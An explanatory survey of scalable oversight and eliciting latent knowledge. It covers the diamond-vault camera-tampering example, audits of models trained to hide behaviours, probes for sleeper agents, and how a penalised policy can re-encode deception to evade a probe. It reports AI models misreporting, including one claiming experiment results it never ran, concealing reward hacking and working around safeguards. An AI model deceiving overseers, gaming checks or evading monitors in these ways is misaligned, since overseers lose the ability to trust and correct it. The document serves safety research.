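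A person can review actions that cannot be undone before the agent takes them. The 2018 proposal suggests splitting the policy into one part that writes a readable plan and another that carries it out once the user approves. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 20 of them cannot be undone. At five minutes each, reviewing those 20 takes 100 minutes, while reviewing all 2,000 would take about 167 hours. Reviewing only the 20 works if the actions are sorted correctly and the reviewer understands the plans. A reviewer who cannot tell whether a database command is safe needs an assistant, and may simply accept its judgment.

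Limited permissions, like the block on the shortcut, make some actions impossible. An agent without access to the bank account cannot empty it, however high a reward it expects and whatever goal it has learned. This is the most dependable of the three measures because it does not require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour. But permissions are too crude to rule out every harmful action. An agent that needs permission to send emails can also use it to send a harmful one, and an agent with a spending limit of $1,000 per payment can make ten payments of $900.

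### Dangers missing from the model or the list

ReQueST could be useful for such agents if the environment model could predict the consequences of their actions. A test copy of the company's software can show what a command does to a database, but not how a customer will react to an email or whether a competitor will exploit a published document. If the environment model leaves out these consequences, people will label the imagined behaviour as harmless.

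The 2018 proposal suggests that people could instead give feedback in ordinary language. For example, the software might ask whether an agent may delete old backups to free up space. People can answer many such questions without a detailed simulation, but the answer may depend on a fact the question omits, such as whether those backups are the only copies.

Constraints have a similar weakness because somebody has to think of each danger. Plaut imagines a coffee-making robot that trained on an empty counter and then finds a vase in its way. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or unimportant. Designers could add a rule about vases, but they cannot list every object that might be on a counter.

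The 2018 proposal notes that constraints place an extra burden on people, who must understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes, and suggests that other agents could assist them. One recursive assistant might propose rules while another looks for harmful plans that obey all of them. If the rule is "never delete a customer record", the second assistant could point out that an agent might overwrite every record with blanks. The user can see at once that this is just as bad and revise the rule to require a backup before any change. Training the second assistant requires no real damage, because the user judges descriptions of plans that nobody has carried out.

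The assistants may still miss a danger, or describe one that the user wrongly dismisses. Forbidding everything uncertain would also leave the agent with nothing to do. A sensible starting point is therefore a short list of permitted actions, such as reading files and writing drafts, which people extend as they learn to judge the results. These limits would keep the agent from breaking the vase, but would also rule out useful physical tasks such as making the coffee.

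## Eliciting what a model knows but its judges do not

When people and their assistants overlook a danger in a plan, the model that made the plan may still have taken it into account. An agent that routes a payment through an obscure account has to predict where the money will end up, even if nobody who reads its plan can. Latent knowledge is information like this that a model represents internally and uses but does not report.

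Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They argue that debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling might not solve it even if they worked as well as anyone could hope.

### A vault whose cameras can be deceived

The example is a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many sensors and defences. Its central part is a predictor, which takes a camera's recording so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose video would get the best rating. People rate the videos rather than the actions because most action sequences are too complicated to follow.

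Suppose one plan stops a thief at the door, while another lets the thief take the diamond and makes the camera keep showing it. Both videos end with a diamond on its pedestal, so both plans get the same rating. Extra cameras would make the deception harder, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them because a more capable system might fake the view from every camera at once, and people would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

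The predictor has information that people lack. To predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after the theft, it must have represented the tampering in some way. The problem is to get it to answer a simple question honestly, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

### Two reporters with the same training score

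Developers could give the predictor an extra output, called a reporter, that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. They would train the reporter on cases that people understand, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

Training could produce a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. Training could also produce a human simulator, which answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

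| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator | Person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A theft with hidden tampering | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose people label 10,000 cases correctly. The direct translator and the human simulator both match every label, so they fit the training data equally well. If the tampering instead fooled people in 50 of the cases, the human simulator would still match every label but the direct translator would match only 9,950, so training would favour the human simulator, which repeats people's mistakes.

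### Better labels and extra penalties

Christiano and colleagues looked for a remedy by playing a game in which one player proposes a way to train the reporter and the other tries to describe a case where it would fail. Any conceivable failure, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the proposal. They chose this strict standard because a method that depends on AI being unable to outwit people might stop working with little warning.

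One proposal is to have a person tamper with the vault and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The person exploits number 9, but an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will get the label wrong. One that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all 100, will get it right but will still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.

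Another proposal is to use AI assistants to improve people's understanding until they can recognise such attacks. Recursive reward modelling is one way to train those assistants, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and do their best. They object that training a neural network to make predictions may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than anything resembling science. A future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take far less compute to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed person that the available compute allows, and fail on everything the predictor has learned beyond what that person knows.

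This objection is about how much computation the method requires. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the same system without it. Assistants might explain everything if they could use much more computation than that.

Developers could also penalise complexity. This might favour the translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over the human simulator, which has to contain a model of how people reason. But if the predictor's concepts differ enough from human ones, the dictionary could be more complex than the model of human reasoning. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since the translator distinguishes a real diamond from a faked image of one. But a bad reporter could earn this reward by varying its answers at random.

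These counterexamples show that good performance on the labelled cases does not rule out a human simulator, though they do not show that a real model would become one.

### A drug that nobody can judge

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike considered what the problem would mean for recursive reward modelling. He described a model that predicts biological processes in detail but has trouble explaining them to people. The model could design a new drug by predicting its effects on the body. A trial would not reveal side effects that take many years to appear.

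An equally capable assistant does not solve this. Suppose the assistant also predicts that the drug will damage the liver after 15 years, and warns the user. The user cannot check the warning or distinguish it from a false warning about a safe drug. Since people judge the assistant's help, both warnings earn the same reward. So the assistant learns to report the dangers that people can confirm, and has no incentive to be accurate about the others.

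Splitting up the evaluation does not help either. The user could assign one assistant to the liver and another to the heart, but each would rely on predictions it cannot explain. A judge can at least examine the steps of an obfuscated argument, but here there is no argument. Leike accepted that assisted people would be no better at judging such drugs than the model is at designing them. Recursive reward modelling would then work poorly unless there was enough margin for error to train on real patients' outcomes.

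### When rejecting the work is costly

As with the unproved prime number, Leike's answer is to reject work that lacks evidence, even though the model may be right. People then have to do the task themselves or use a less efficient method. This is an alignment tax, the practical disadvantage of using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Leike thought a large tax would be acceptable in alignment research because an automated researcher would not have to compete in a market. It might also discover a better way to elicit latent knowledge.

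Medicine is a harder test. In a hypothetical example, a model designs ten drugs. Eight would each save 1,000 lives, and the other two would each cause 3,000 deaths through side effects that develop slowly.

| Decision | Net lives saved |
|---|---|
| Reject all ten | 0 |
| Approve all ten | 8 × 1,000 − 2 × 3,000 = 2,000 |
| Approve only the eight safe drugs | 8,000 |

In this example, rejecting every drug is worse than approving every drug, and both are much worse than using what the model knows. If only one drug in ten were harmful, approving all of them would save 6,000 lives, and the pressure to abandon Leike's rule would be even greater. A country that approved the drugs would also look successful for years, because the benefits would come before the deaths.

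Rejecting the AI's plan is no safer in the vault, because the user may lose the diamond if a skilled thief is already at work. The plan that deceives the camera comes with a convincing video, so it does not obviously lack evidence. To be sure of rejecting it, the user would have to reject every plan they could not follow, including the ones that would stop the thief. Christiano and colleagues feared that if plans people could not follow worked very well, someone would use them despite the risk.

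So Leike's rule suits research that can wait and tasks that people can do another way without giving up too much. He also doubted that the problem was common, because a common problem should have been easier to find in the models of 2022.

### A planner and a supervisor with the same data

Christiano also wants AI to help people judge AI, but the arrangement he described in December 2022 differs from Leike's. In his, one model has two outputs, a planner and a supervisor. The planner earns reward when people with AI assistance approve of the consequences of its plans. The supervisor answers questions about those plans and earns reward when people with AI assistance judge its answers accurate. Both use the same data from the environment, and training shapes the model's internal computation to serve both tasks.

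In recursive reward modelling, an assistant may have learned from different data than the agent it helps to judge. For example, if an agent that designs drugs has trained on millions of laboratory results and its critic has trained only on published articles, the critic cannot warn about something that appears only in the laboratory results. Christiano's arrangement avoids this problem because the supervisor observes everything the planner observes.

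Sharing data and parameters makes the model's knowledge available to the supervisor, but the supervisor may still not use all of it in its answers. Its reward comes from people's judgements, so it could learn to say what those people would conclude. Christiano said that his own work focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands something about a plan but the supervisor does not use that understanding to answer questions.

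A sceptic asked how the supervisor could judge plans more dangerous than any it had seen in training. Christiano asked why the planner would be able to generalise to such plans when the supervisor could not. The vault example suggests one possible answer, which is that the camera's next images correct a bad prediction, while only a person, who may be wrong, corrects a bad answer.

### The discriminator-critique gap

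Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much a model can detect about the flaws in its own work but does not report to people. They trained one model to write summaries, criticise them and, as a discriminator, estimate whether a summary had a flaw. Because the same model did all three tasks, its criticisms could in principle draw on anything the discriminator used.

The model first wrote two summaries of the same text. The discriminator then kept the one it considered less likely to have a flaw. Separately, the model criticised both summaries, a person judged whether each criticism was valid and how serious it was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious criticism. Finally, people rated the summaries that each method had kept. The discriminator-critique gap is

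quality of the discriminator's choices − quality of the choices based on criticisms.

One measure of quality is how often the chosen summary beats one picked at random from the pair, counting a tie as half a win. Perfect choices would score 75%, because the random pick is the same summary half the time. If, as a made-up example, the discriminator scored 62% and the criticisms scored 58%, the gap would be four percentage points. The model could then avoid some bad summaries without being able to tell a person what was wrong with them.

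Saunders and colleagues found a positive gap for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, meaning that the discriminator's choices were better than those based on criticisms. The gap was negative for addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but they also got better at detecting flaws.

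Leike found the gap surprisingly small. He reported that OpenAI had since struggled to find a clean example of the problem, even with a set of programs it had made for the purpose. But it worried him that the gap did not shrink as models grew.

A positive gap can appear even if the model has not detected a specific flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that the discriminator might instead recognise the style of a contractor who tends to make mistakes. The measurement also favours the criticisms, because a person discards the invalid ones, so the model can get credit for a lucky guess.

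A small gap is even harder to interpret, because the discriminator learned from people's labels. If people overlook a certain kind of flaw, the discriminator learns to miss it too and becomes a human simulator. The criticisms also miss the flaw, so the gap is zero even if the model represents the flaw internally. A gap of zero would therefore be no reassurance about the drug with slow side effects. The method measures knowledge that people's labels can bring out but the model's criticisms do not. It does not measure the kind of knowledge in the vault example, which the labels cannot bring out either.

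Leike argued that a model could hardly hide relevant knowledge from a discriminator, since training should find any simple function of the model's internal activity that predicts the labels. McAleese and colleagues tested discriminators with reliable labels, because they knew which programs contained an inserted bug. In the 10% of cases where their largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. They tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to extract what a model knows, and left the gap to future work.

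### Facts that a model ranks first but never writes

A later measurement compares what a model's internal activity reveals with what its outputs reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. For one question,

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

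Suppose there are two correct wordings and five wrong answers, which makes ten pairs. If a score based on the model's outputs ranks six pairs correctly, K is 0.6. If a score based on its internal activity ranks nine correctly, K is 0.9, and the model has hidden knowledge, with a relative gap of 50%.

The researchers asked three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on facts such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They had trained the probe on other questions with known answers. They compared this score with the probability that the model would write an answer and the probability that it would call the answer true.

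The probe ranked answers better in all three models, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma but only 14% for Meta's Llama. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right one. On 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, even though none of the model's 1,000 samples contained it. Sampling more answers and choosing the best would hardly help in these cases.

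This is much better evidence of unreported knowledge than the gap in summaries. It is not evidence that the models were concealing anything, since they may have been bad at putting what they had stored into words. Training the probe also required about 2,000 questions with known answers. Researchers can collect such questions about who wrote a book, but not about the long-term effects of new drugs.

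### Looking for the truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to do without such a list. It pairs each question with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", and trains a probe to give probabilities p₊ and p₋ that the two versions are true. Training minimises

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term penalises contradictions, because the two probabilities should add up to one. The second penalises indecision. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has 0.25. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites this work among the evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. In 2022 Leike thought that reading a model's beliefs directly was a possible remedy, if the results held up.

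However, a person's beliefs can be consistent too. Suppose the diamond has been stolen and the question is whether it is still there. A probe for the truth might give 0.1 to "yes" and 0.9 to "no", while a probe for what a person would conclude from the video might give 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no". Both have a loss of 0.01, so the search could find either.

To test whether a method recovers the truth, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. In 2023 Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to do this on cue. *MechELK* (2026) still uses them as a benchmark, with 1,200 factual questions.

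### Extracting knowledge that models withhold

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. Another followed instructions in a simple code without revealing what they meant. A third gave advice suited to the user's gender while claiming not to know it. A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret, much as a weaker judge might have to supervise a stronger agent.

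Prefilling was the most effective method. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and the model continues from there. A variant has the model continue the user's next message, since it may have learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time with the coded instructions and the user's gender. They mostly failed with the secret word because training had strongly suppressed it, but asking for the word in another language helped.

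Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped less. When someone asks for the secret directly, the model can refuse without representing the secret internally, so there may be nothing for the tools to detect. Cywiński and colleagues also found that these tools had worked unrealistically well on the secret word in an earlier version of the experiment, because the training data contained little besides the secret and left an obvious trace in the model.

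It may be easier to get the truth from models trained to keep one secret than from models that learned to mislead in ordinary development. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied Chinese models that their developers trained to censor political topics. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for example, often make false statements about the Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly. The researchers asked two of these models 90 questions and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts.

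With ten attempts at each question, the smaller model's answers normally included 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning that encouraged honesty on unrelated topics, they included 73%. The fine-tuning data did not contain the censored facts, so the model must already have learned them.

| Method | Models with a trained secret (Cywiński and colleagues) | Censored models (Casademunt and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
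| Write the start of the model's reply | Over 90% success in two of three settings | Revealed more facts |
| Write the start of the user's next message | Over 90% success in two of three settings | Made answers less honest |
| Show examples of open or truthful answers | Little effect | Among the most effective |
| Have the model continue a plain text, without the chat format | Not tested | Among the most effective |
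| Fine-tune on general honesty | Not tested | From 26% to 73% of facts in the smaller model |
| Read internal features with a sparse autoencoder | Some help, but less than prefilling | No clear benefit |

Continuing the user's message was among the best methods in one study but worsened results in the other, so an auditor cannot assume that a method that works on one kind of concealment will work on another. No method removed all the false answers from the censored models. The two best methods that need no access to a model's internals also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

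Some methods may work by disrupting the model's censorship rather than by making it more honest. Filling the conversation with examples helped even when the examples were unrelated to truthfulness, and fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also helped. Disruption is still useful to an auditor, but it may fail against a model that has learned to withhold information more robustly.

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models whether their own answers were accurate. When they presented an answer as another model's work, the censored models judged it almost as well as an uncensored model did. When they asked for a confession instead, the smaller model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones. The first result suggests that a model can truthfully criticise falsehoods it would itself tell, which is encouraging for recursive reward modelling. But nobody had trained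 these models to please a judge who believed the falsehoods, as could happen to an assistant in a recursive scheme.

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the secret or could look up the facts, so they could tell which methods worked and stop when they had found the truth. An auditor of the vault would not know whether a reassuring answer meant that the diamond was safe or that the method had failed.

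### Describing the judge to the model

Harris and colleagues try to use the model's latent knowledge during training. They tell the model how reliable its judge is, reward it as that judge would, and later ask it to answer as if the judge were more reliable than any in training. They hope the model learns how its answers should depend on the judge's reliability, and so uses what it knows when the judge is described as reliable enough.

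In one experiment, a user proposed an answer to a simple addition problem and the model said whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting it earned s points, where s measured how much the judge liked agreement. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt described how much the judge liked agreement. In the final test, the prompt described a judge who gave no credit for mistaken agreement.

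The model accepted 22% of wrong answers in this test, compared with 48% for a model trained on the same kind of rewards without descriptions. Mismatched descriptions gave no benefit, so the extra text alone does not explain the improvement. Results varied a lot between runs, and the method worked well in only six of nine.

The experiment was easier than the vault problem because the researchers knew the correct sums. They needed these to calculate the training rewards whenever s was below 1, and those rewards already favoured the truth. They could not provide such rewards for a theft that no judge can detect. Without them, a model told to expect a perfect judge might answer as an exceptionally careful person would, and that person could still trust the camera.

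## Interpretability as a tool for judges and as an alternative

Most methods for eliciting latent knowledge question a model or retrain it. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's internal computation in terms people can understand, which could let them compare the model's answers with what happens inside it. Suppose a programming agent hides a login backdoor in a payment system of 200,000 lines. A reviewer may never open the right file, but the agent probably represented the backdoor in some form while writing it. A tool that recognised this representation could show the reviewer where to look.

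### Evidence, check or replacement

In a recursive scheme, an assistant could show the judge a reading from an interpretability tool as evidence. It might report that an internal feature associated with backdoors was active while the agent wrote a certain line, and the judge would then read that line. For this to work, the tool has to pick up something relevant, the assistant has to notice it, and the judge has to be able to confirm it. If these conditions hold, the tool can be wrong half the time and still be worth using, because a false lead takes only a few minutes to check.

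Developers could also use an interpretability tool as an independent check. They would train an agent by reward modelling, inspect it with the tool, and refuse to release it if they found signs of deception. They may be unable to confirm these signs from the agent's behaviour, because a deceptively aligned agent behaves well whenever it expects people to look. Developers therefore need to know how often the tool misses deception or raises a false alarm. They also need to be sure training has not taught the agent to defeat the tool.

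The most ambitious use of interpretability is to replace the judging of behaviour. Developers would read what the policy predicts its plan will do, and reward it on that basis. This requires a tool that can translate everything relevant in the model into human terms, which amounts to solving the latent knowledge problem. Even with a perfect translation, someone would still have to judge the predicted outcome, such as whether closing two small hospitals to open a large one is a good exchange. Hubinger lists a version without an agent, called microscope AI, in which people study what a predictive model has learned and make the decisions themselves.

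The 2018 proposal for recursive reward modelling allows interpretability to be used as evidence but does not depend on it. Feedback on how an agent reached a result is optional, and the proposal says this feedback could be difficult to give if the policy is not very interpretable. It also says the reward model is likely to be easier to interpret than the policy, provided that judging behaviour is easier than producing it.

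### Inspection as part of training

Hubinger analysed a variant in 2020 that makes inspection compulsory. It combines recursive reward modelling with relaxed adversarial training. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train the model on them. They cannot do this for a policy that is waiting for an event they are unable to stage. In the relaxed version, the overseer only has to estimate how likely the model is to do something deceptive or catastrophic, using interpretability tools among other evidence. Training then lowers that estimate. In effect, the policy maximises

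reward − μ · P(deceptive or catastrophic behaviour),

where μ sets how much the second term counts. The overseer is a person assisted by the current model, and supplies both the feedback behind the reward and the estimate of P. The reward model also undergoes inspection, because it is a neural network that could develop a goal of its own.

An easier option would be to inspect the model once, after training. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, called this a "mulligan", after the golf term for a second try, because developers who find a problem can throw the model away and start again. Hubinger thought this check would quite plausibly catch a model that had learned a wrong goal but was not hiding it, such as the robot that wants only a clean floor. He thought it was unlikely to catch a deceptive model, because it could be very hard to build tools that withstand a model trying to trick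 them. He therefore wanted to prevent deception from arising.

Detecting deceptive reasoning directly may be difficult even early in training, so Hubinger suggests verifying a simpler property that rules it out, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how closely the output matches what a person would answer, rather than by its consequences. It therefore has no reason to behave well now in order to protect a goal it could pursue later.

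### Hubinger's four tests

Hubinger applied the same four tests to each of his 11 proposals. One test, outer alignment, is whether people would like a model that really optimised the training objective. One way to find out is to consider what perfect, endless training would produce. For imitative amplification, the result would be the huge tree of people, whose behaviour we can at least reason about.

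In recursive reward modelling, each person in the tree consults a model that maximises a reward learned from another person, who consults another such model, and so on. It is not known what even one round of reward modelling converges to in the limit. The result depends on how good the person's feedback is, whether the agent can trick the person, and whether the reward model itself starts to optimise for something. The tree contains many such rounds, and some could involve deception, so Hubinger calls the alignment of the whole tree "a very open question". This doubt is more basic than the concern that errors accumulate, because it applies even to a single level.

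The variant relies mainly on inspection to meet the second test, inner alignment. Myopia is harder to use here than in imitative amplification, because reward modelling rewards actions for their later results. Developers might instead verify that the model optimises for nothing beyond the current task. Hubinger expects this to be significantly harder, because it may be a less natural way for a model to behave.

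The model that helps with inspection is also trained by reward modelling. If reward modelling produces deception more often than imitation does, the overseer has a harder job and less reliable help. But if reward modelling makes models better at using interpretability tools, inspection could work better than in imitative amplification. Hubinger leaves open which effect is larger.

The remaining tests concern competition. Training competitiveness is whether a team that is ahead could use the method without losing its lead. Recursive reward modelling needs only feedback, not demonstrations, but it has to train one general model on a collection of poorly defined tasks. Inspection adds more work, especially if models keep failing it because they are too opaque. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI. A scheme does better on this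 test if its models can have ideas that no person would.

### Searching models for planted behaviour

Inspection needs tools that can find deception. Hubinger pointed out that teaching a model to catch deception seems to require deceptive models, which developers are trying not to create.

Auditing games get around this by creating such models on purpose. In a 2025 game, Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. Four teams that did not know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded. People cannot play again once they know the answer, so the game provides little evidence about which tools work best.

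In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI investigator that could start fresh each time. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

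| What the investigator could do besides chat | Audits with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Alter the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three successful methods, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator. Without the helper, these methods did no better than chat alone. An audit also counted as successful if any of the ten guesses was right, so a successful audit could include nine wrong guesses. A developer who did not know the answer would still have to work out which guess to believe.

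The three best methods do not examine the model's internals. Tools that do gave mixed results, depending on how the researchers had trained the model. Five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then had fairly mild training against confessing. Success stayed at about 34% on models that learned from examples of the behaviour and had the same mild training. After stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered success by between three and four percentage points on both types of model.

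Internal tools sometimes supplied the crucial clue. With chat alone, the investigator identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator found features related to governing AI, asked the model about AI policy, and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 audits. But writing the start of the model's reply, with the helper's prompts, worked in 15 of 16.

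In other audits, the investigator had a clue but did not use it. In one, the model wrote programs that passed tests by including the expected answers. The autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles. This is a problem for using interpretability as evidence in a recursive scheme, because the assistant may fail to tell the judge what matters even when the tool works.

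Tools also produced false leads. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, the model often admitted to misalignment it did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these admissions. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that most of their results concern a single base model and that narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces, so problems that emerge in ordinary training could be harder to find. However, a more capable investigator might make better use of the same tools.

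### Probes that run all the time

A probe needs less computation than an investigator because it only has to classify internal activity that the model produces anyway, so developers could apply it to every answer. They train it on examples labelled honest or deceptive. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier probes that detected when "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a certain trigger, were about to misbehave. The researchers had planted this misbehaviour, so they could collect examples of it. They can't collect examples of deception that nobody has noticed, and a probe trained on clumsy lies may not recognise other kinds of deception.

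As with detectors of distribution shift, most alarms will be false if misbehaviour is rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that in internal use, the model worked around a safeguard or launched agents without permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A probe that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary outputs would raise about 100 or more false alarms for every such case, even if it caught them all. An AI investigator might make this manageable by sorting the alarms, but the result would then depend on the investigator as well as the probe.

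### Reading a model before release

Anthropic already uses interpretability in its assessments of new models. *White-Box Interpretability*, a page on Anthropic's methods, describes a sparse autoencoder applied to Claude Mythos Preview, whose labelled features include "avoiding suspicion" and "security bypass". The researchers used gradients to estimate which features influenced the model's output, since a feature can be active without influencing it.

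For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the model's internal activity at one point in a text into an English description. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside these descriptions, looking for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote or went beyond its visible behaviour. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

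In one transcript, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version won decisively "in my runs", although it had not run anything. The descriptions of its internal activity at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". That description was clearly right, because the model had no tool for running code in that session. A careful reader could have caught the lie from the missing tool alone.

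In another, the model spent many simulated months supporting an emotionally dependent user, and behaved well. Nobody mentioned a test, but the descriptions repeatedly referred to a graded exercise. Behaviour alone does not provide this kind of information. Such information is also harder to confirm, although much later the model's written reasoning briefly considered whether the situation was a roleplay or a consistency test.

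Anthropic concluded that none of the findings indicated significant misalignment. The analysis covered only transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and all the internal readings came from an early version of the model. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for the analysis, so readers cannot tell how many such findings an entirely honest model would have produced.

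The assessment of Mythos 5.2 quantified some of these readings. As cheema explains, one AI model inspected each transcript with interpretability tools, and another scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected an internal state to a concrete choice. By this measure, awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures depend on the judgement of the two AI models as well as on the tools. They are not comparable with the figure of about 29% for Mythos Preview, which according to *claude mythos preview* counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice.

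Researchers can get firmer evidence by changing a representation and observing how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic suppressed the representations of being tested in one of its Mythos models, the model behaved deceptively more often, with a larger increase than in recent earlier models. Such experiments can help show whether awareness of the test made a model look better than it was.

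### When the reading becomes a reward

If developers lower a policy's reward whenever a tool flags deception, the policy can avoid the penalty either by no longer deceiving people or by representing the deception in a form the tool does not recognise.

Suppose a policy has two internal numbers, u and v, and hides a flaw whenever they add up to 1. Hiding the flaw earns 1 extra point. Researchers train a probe while the policy uses only u, so the probe reads only u. They then subtract twice the probe's reading from the policy's score.

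| Policy | u | v | Hides the flaw? | Probe reads | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| Becomes honest | 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Uses v instead | 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |

Both changes stop the probe from firing, but the policy gets more reward by switching to v. Training might reach honesty first if that is the smaller change. But as long as hiding flaws increases reward, training still pushes the policy toward the last row, where the developers' probe shows no problem. The probe has become a learned reward, and policies trained hard against a learned reward tend to find its errors.

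*AuditBench* provides related evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues trained its models to conceal their behaviour. They drew out confessions with prompts, had another model rewrite them as answers that revealed nothing, and trained the models on these answers. A stronger version of the training also penalised the original confessions. The models then confessed much less often but still displayed the hidden behaviours. Average success across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from examples and undergone the stronger training. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

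This training targeted what the models wrote, so it did not directly test a penalty on internal activity. It does show that training can remove a warning sign and leave the problem in place. The internal tools also stopped helping after the stronger training, although nobody had trained the models against those tools. Developers who penalise one signal therefore cannot assume that the others will remain as informative. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists this general danger separately, as "contamination or 'Goodharting'". The second term refers to the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

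Using the tool only to accept or reject finished models creates much less pressure. Suppose the tool catches 80% of deceptive models and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. If half of all training runs produce a deceptive model, 18% of the models that pass will be deceptive. Restarting training until a model passes does not raise that figure if the runs are independent. But if 95% of runs produce a deceptive model, 81% of the models that pass will be deceptive, so this approach works well only if training often produces sound models without it.

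In Hubinger's variant, therefore, a check after training may come too late to catch a deceptive model, while a penalty during training may teach the model to hide its deception. Hubinger hoped that overseers would catch deception before a model became good at concealing it, and that myopia would be easier to verify than honesty. Developers could also use some tools in training and keep others for the final check, but *AuditBench* suggests that the reserved tools may become somewhat less useful too.

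### Three approaches compared

Interpretability, eliciting latent knowledge and recursive reward modelling overlap because an assistant can use any method that works, but they give people different things to examine and depend on different assumptions.

| | Recursive reward modelling | Eliciting latent knowledge | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people observe | The work, and assistants' reports on it | The model's answers about what it knows | Readings of the model's internal activity |
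| What it assumes | Judging is easier than producing at every level, and errors stay limited | Some method favours answers that report what the model knows over answers that people would believe | The tool recognises the concepts that matter, and training has not changed how the model represents them |
| How it fails | People and assistants overlook the same flaw, and the policy learns to produce it | The model repeats what a well-informed person would conclude | The tool misses the problem, gives a false lead, or finds a clue that nobody uses |
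| Best evidence | Critics helped weaker AI judges label work in three of five pairs of models | Fine-tuning for honesty raised the share of censored facts in one model's answers from 26% to 73% | Internal tools raised audit success from 40% to 47% on the easiest models, but not on harder ones |
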